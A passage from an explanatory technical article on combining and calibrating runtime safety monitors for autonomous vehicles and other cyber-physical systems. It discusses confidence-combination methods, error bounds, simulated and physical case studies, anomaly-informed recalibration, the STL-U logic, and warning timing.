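If both monitors' confidences are correct, the probability that both assumptions hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. It is 0.7 if the assumptions never fail together, because their failure probabilities then add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It is 0.8 if the first assumption fails only when the second does too. The product of the two confidences, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, lies within this range.

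The equal-weight average lies above the range, so it is too high no matter how the assumptions are related. Averaging suits several estimates of the same event, such as two forecasts of rain, but $A_1$ and $A_2$ are different events. Ruchkin and colleagues make each weight inversely proportional to the monitor's variance. A monitor that output about 0.7 in every situation would have hardly any variance, so it would get nearly all the weight despite providing no information.

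The power product is a deliberately low estimate of the probability that both assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, under certain independence conditions, this probability is at least $x^2$ when the confidences of two perfectly calibrated monitors multiply to $x$. The power product outputs this lower limit, $x^2$.

Logistic regression learns from recordings how the two outputs together relate to the assumptions. Sequential Bayes starts from a prior confidence $C_0$ and multiplies it at each step by how much more common the current pair of outputs is when both assumptions hold:

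$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cdot \frac{P(M_1, M_2 \mid A_1 \wedge A_2)}{P(M_1, M_2)}$$

Successive outputs come from overlapping observations, so the rule can count the same evidence many times.

### When failures share a cause

The right combination also depends on the formula. Suppose a car has two redundant sensors that work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and one working sensor is enough. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

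$$P(A_1 \vee A_2) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) - P(A_1 \wedge A_2) = 0.9 + 0.8 - 0.72 = 0.98.$$

| Relation between failures | Both must hold | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| They are independent | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| They fully share a cause | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Ruchkin and colleagues remark that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. This is true of the redundant sensors, for which a shared cause raises the probability of failure from 2 percent to as much as 10 percent. A shared cause has the opposite effect on two assumptions that must both hold. If dusk makes both the detector and the motion forecast unreliable, their failures tend to coincide, and the probability that both assumptions hold is higher than the product, 0.72. The product is too high when the failures coincide less often than they would by chance, though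 in this example by at most 0.02.

### How large the error can be

The combined confidence is about the assumptions, but the car needs to know about safety. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the ECE of the combined confidence, measured against safety, is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the chance that the real system stays safe when it behaves in a way that the model doesn't cover,
- the chance that the modelled system stays safe when it violates the assumptions,
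- the ECE of the combined confidence measured against the assumptions.

If a system usually stays safe when its assumptions fail, low confidence in those assumptions is a false alarm, so these safe outcomes count towards the error. The proof for the CCE requires only that the assumptions guarantee safety, because unexpected safety can't make a monitor overconfident.

The third quantity has its own limits, which Ruchkin and colleagues prove for two assumptions. They require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, and each monitor to contain all the relevant information about its own assumption. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the monitors' maximum calibration errors, the limit for the product is usually

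$$\sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1 e_2.$$

The limit for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it guarantees very little. Even the limit for the product can be loose. In the first case study, the two monitors had maximum errors of 0.157 and 0.322, which puts the limit at 0.53 before adding the variances, but the measured ECE was 0.087.

### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

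The first case study is the mountain car, a standard simulated benchmark. The car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Ruchkin and colleagues count a run as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption relates the starting position to the sensor noise, and the other is that the car moves as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible hills. They recorded 2,002 runs, on average half of them on the steeper hill.

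The second study uses a detailed simulation of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline to look for cracks. The vehicle is safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One assumption concerns the vehicle's position and heading, and the other is that it moves as modelled. The second assumption fails in the third of the 194 runs where a fin gets stuck.

In both studies, the first monitor simulates many possible states and computes what share of them, weighted by how well they fit the observations, satisfies the first assumption. The second monitor tests whether the last few observations are consistent with the motion model. The table shows how well each monitor and each combination predicted safety. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so an AUC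 of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor of safety | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
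| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

All five combinations distinguish safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone, but calibration improves less consistently. The product roughly halves the ECE in the car study. For the vehicle, its ECE of 0.107 is practically the same as the first monitor's 0.111, since results varied by about 0.03 between random splits of the data. Sequential Bayes discriminates best for the vehicle but has the worst calibration for the car, as one would expect if it counts the same evidence more than once.

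The results also fit the theory. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe in 18 percent of cases and the vehicle in 6 percent. Adding these rates to the product's ECE against the assumptions gives upper limits on its ECE against safety of 0.27 for the car and 0.17 for the vehicle. Both measured values are below their limits.

Conservative tuning with $\lambda = 0.8$ had mixed success. For the vehicle, it lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.080 but raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.310. In the car study, the ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.223, while the CCE fell only from 0.180 to 0.176. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the second monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious where its output was 0.9 or more. Logistic regression became more conservative in both studies. The researchers suggest using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of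 safety".

Neither study involved object detection or human motion, and both used simulations. A car that assumes its detector has missed nobody would need a monitor for that assumption, but a missed pedestrian produces no confidence score that the monitor could use.

### Predicting safety from camera images

CoCo needs a model that engineers can verify, which a network that steers directly from camera images may not have. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead trained networks to predict from recent images and control actions whether a system will be safe a given number of steps later. They compared a monolithic predictor, which predicts safety directly from the images, with a composite one. The composite predictor compresses the images, forecasts how the scene will develop, and then classifies the forecast scene as safe or unsafe.

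They tested the predictors on a simulated racing car that must stay on its track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car that must stay in its lane. The table compares one predictor of each design on the racing car. The F1 scores are for yes-or-no predictions of safety.

| Racing car | 60 steps ahead | 120 steps ahead | 180 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
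| F1 score, composite | 94.6% | 89.4% | 79.0% |
| F1 score, monolithic | 88.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe, composite | 18.2% | 27.0% | 35.7% |
| Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe, monolithic | 27.3% | 39.5% | 54.1% |
| ECE before recalibration, monolithic | 0.072 | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| ECE after recalibration, monolithic | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Mao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that composite predictors do better over long horizons. At 180 steps, three of the composite predictors had lower F1 scores than all four monolithic ones, although every composite predictor mistook fewer unsafe outcomes for safe ones.

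The last two rows show why they recommend predicting a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. At 180 steps, the monolithic predictor labels more than half of the unsafe outcomes as safe, but after recalibration its probabilities closely match the observed frequencies. Calibration was worse on the physical car, where the same type of predictor had an ECE of 0.075 after recalibration at the longest horizon.

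They also use conformal prediction to put a margin around each probability. They sort the validation examples into bins of similar confidence, draw many random samples from each bin, and measure the gap between the mean prediction and the share of safe outcomes in each sample. The margin is large enough to cover the gap in 95 percent of samples. It averaged 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the physical car. The margins contained the errors on test data slightly more often than required.

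The guarantee applies to averages over samples from a bin, not to single predictions. A bin with a mean prediction of 0.7 could contain some moments with a true probability of 0.9 and others with 0.5, and the average would still be right. The margins are also wide for planning. A predicted safety probability of 0.99 with a margin of 0.09 can't show that the risk is below 1 percent.

Forecast images look different from real ones, which can cause errors in the part of the composite predictor that labels scenes safe or unsafe. Mao and colleagues adjust that part slightly for each image so that its labels are consistent and confident across several altered copies of that image. On strongly distorted racing-car images, this reduced the share of unsafe scenes labeled safe from 53 to 7 percent. The adjustment favors confident labels whether or not they are correct, and these tests evaluated the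 labels but not their calibration.

### Lowering confidence when something looks unusual

Ordinary recalibration applies the same correction in daylight and in the dark. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, make the correction depend on how unusual the situation is. They compute two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The perception score $\rho$ measures how badly a network trained on normal images reconstructs the recent ones. The dynamics score $\delta$ measures how far the steering pattern and the uncertainty of a learned motion model depart from normal driving. Both raise the temperature used in temperature scaling:

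$$T = T_k \exp(w_\rho\, \rho + w_\delta\, \delta)$$

Here $T_k$ is the ordinary temperature for a forecast $k$ steps ahead, and the two weights come from training on artificially altered data. With $T_k = 1$, $w_\rho = 1$ and a perception score of 1, the temperature is 2.7, so a safety confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.75. Before this correction, the system averages its predictions for the current image and eight slightly altered copies.

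The team tested the method on a small physical car on an indoor track. They split the normal data by drive rather than by frame. The test drives comprised 22,253 frames with four problems absent from the calibration data. The table gives the ECE averaged over horizons from 5 to 50 steps. The density-based method, the best of the existing methods, also raises the temperature for unfamiliar inputs.

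| Problem | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-based method | Anomaly-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Delayed or frozen images | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 0.116 |

The dynamics score contributed almost nothing to this result, since the average was also 0.116 with the perception score alone. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon pushes the car off its usual line, so the camera images become unusual too. The dynamics score helped slightly in detecting steering faults, and it might matter more for faults that don't affect the camera images.

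The improvement in ECE is real but easy to overrate. Between 43 and 71 percent of the frames in the four tests were safe, so a monitor that always output 0.5 would have had an average ECE of about 0.11. The anomaly-informed monitor is more useful because it ranks situations by how likely they are to stay safe, but its ranking depends mainly on the underlying predictor. That predictor had an AUC of 0.547 when predicting 50 steps ahead in the dark, barely better than chance.

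A higher temperature also raises low values towards 0.5. In the example with a temperature of 2.7, a safety confidence of 0.05 rises to 0.25. If the car switches to a backup controller below 0.2, darkness could therefore prevent a justified switch. Engineers could avoid this by having the anomaly score trigger a separate response.

The method relies on the assumption that artificial and real problems with the same anomaly scores have about the same effect on safety. The tests support this assumption for four problems on one track. The method has no formal guarantee, and the team leaves conformal guarantees to future work.

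### Requirements that extend over time

Many safety requirements cover a period of time, such as "the car stays more than 2 metres from the pedestrian for the next 3 seconds". *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a logic called STL-U for checking such requirements against uncertain forecasts. The forecast gives a normal distribution for each moment, and a chosen confidence level turns each distribution into an interval. A forecast satisfies a requirement strongly if all values in the intervals meet it, and weakly if some do. The method can also compute the highest confidence level at which the forecast satisfies the requirement strongly. If the levels for three moments are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the level for meeting the requirement at all three is the lowest, 0.80.

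This level differs from the probability that the system will meet the requirement. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a value must stay above 8, and the level at the first moment is 0.20 because the widest central range entirely above 8 contains 20 percent of the distribution. The upper half of the remaining 80 percent is also above 8, so the probability at that moment is 0.60. Taking the lowest level over all moments has the same weakness as judging a drone's path by its most dangerous moment.

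Ma and colleagues tested the logic on air-quality and traffic forecasts and in a simulated city with 390 requirements. Checking 130,000 forecasts took 281 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds each, which would be fast enough for a car.

### What a warning can trigger, and when

Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that when confidence falls, a system can switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a human for help. A car can also slow down.

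A backup controller may be a simpler program that only brakes within the lane, but it must be able to keep the car safe from its current position and speed. It won't help if it relies on the same blinded camera. A human driver needs time to understand the situation. If the driver takes five seconds to respond, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres, so it should start slowing as soon as it calls for help.

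The rule for deciding when to brake also applies here. If a crash is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary switch to the backup controller, the car should switch when its confidence in safety falls below 0.99. This requires the confidence to be well calibrated near 1, where conservative tuning failed in the mountain-car study.

Even perfect calibration doesn't ensure that a warning comes in time. Suppose half of all 20-second drives end in a crash. One monitor outputs 0.5 until one second before the end, then correctly switches to 0 or 1. Another makes the same switch after 5 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds of warning. Both have an ECE of 0. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 2.5 seconds to stop. With one second of warning, it would still be travelling at 37 km/h at the moment of the crash. Ruchkin and colleagues did not measure how long before a failure the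 confidence dropped in either case study.

The monitor's delay reduces the warning time further. The anomaly-informed method takes 0.52 seconds when it processes everything from scratch, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. Mao and colleagues propose updating the safety prediction every frame, which takes about 15 milliseconds, and the anomaly scores only every ten frames. The perception score also averages over the last 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames per second, so it may react slowly when a car drives into a dark tunnel.

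Predicting further ahead leaves more time to react but makes warnings less reliable. For the simulated racing car, extending the horizon from 60 to 180 steps doubled the share of unsafe outcomes that the composite predictor mistook for safe, from 18 to 36 percent. A car could use both horizons, slowing gently when the long-range forecast is doubtful and braking hard only when the short-range forecast confirms the danger.
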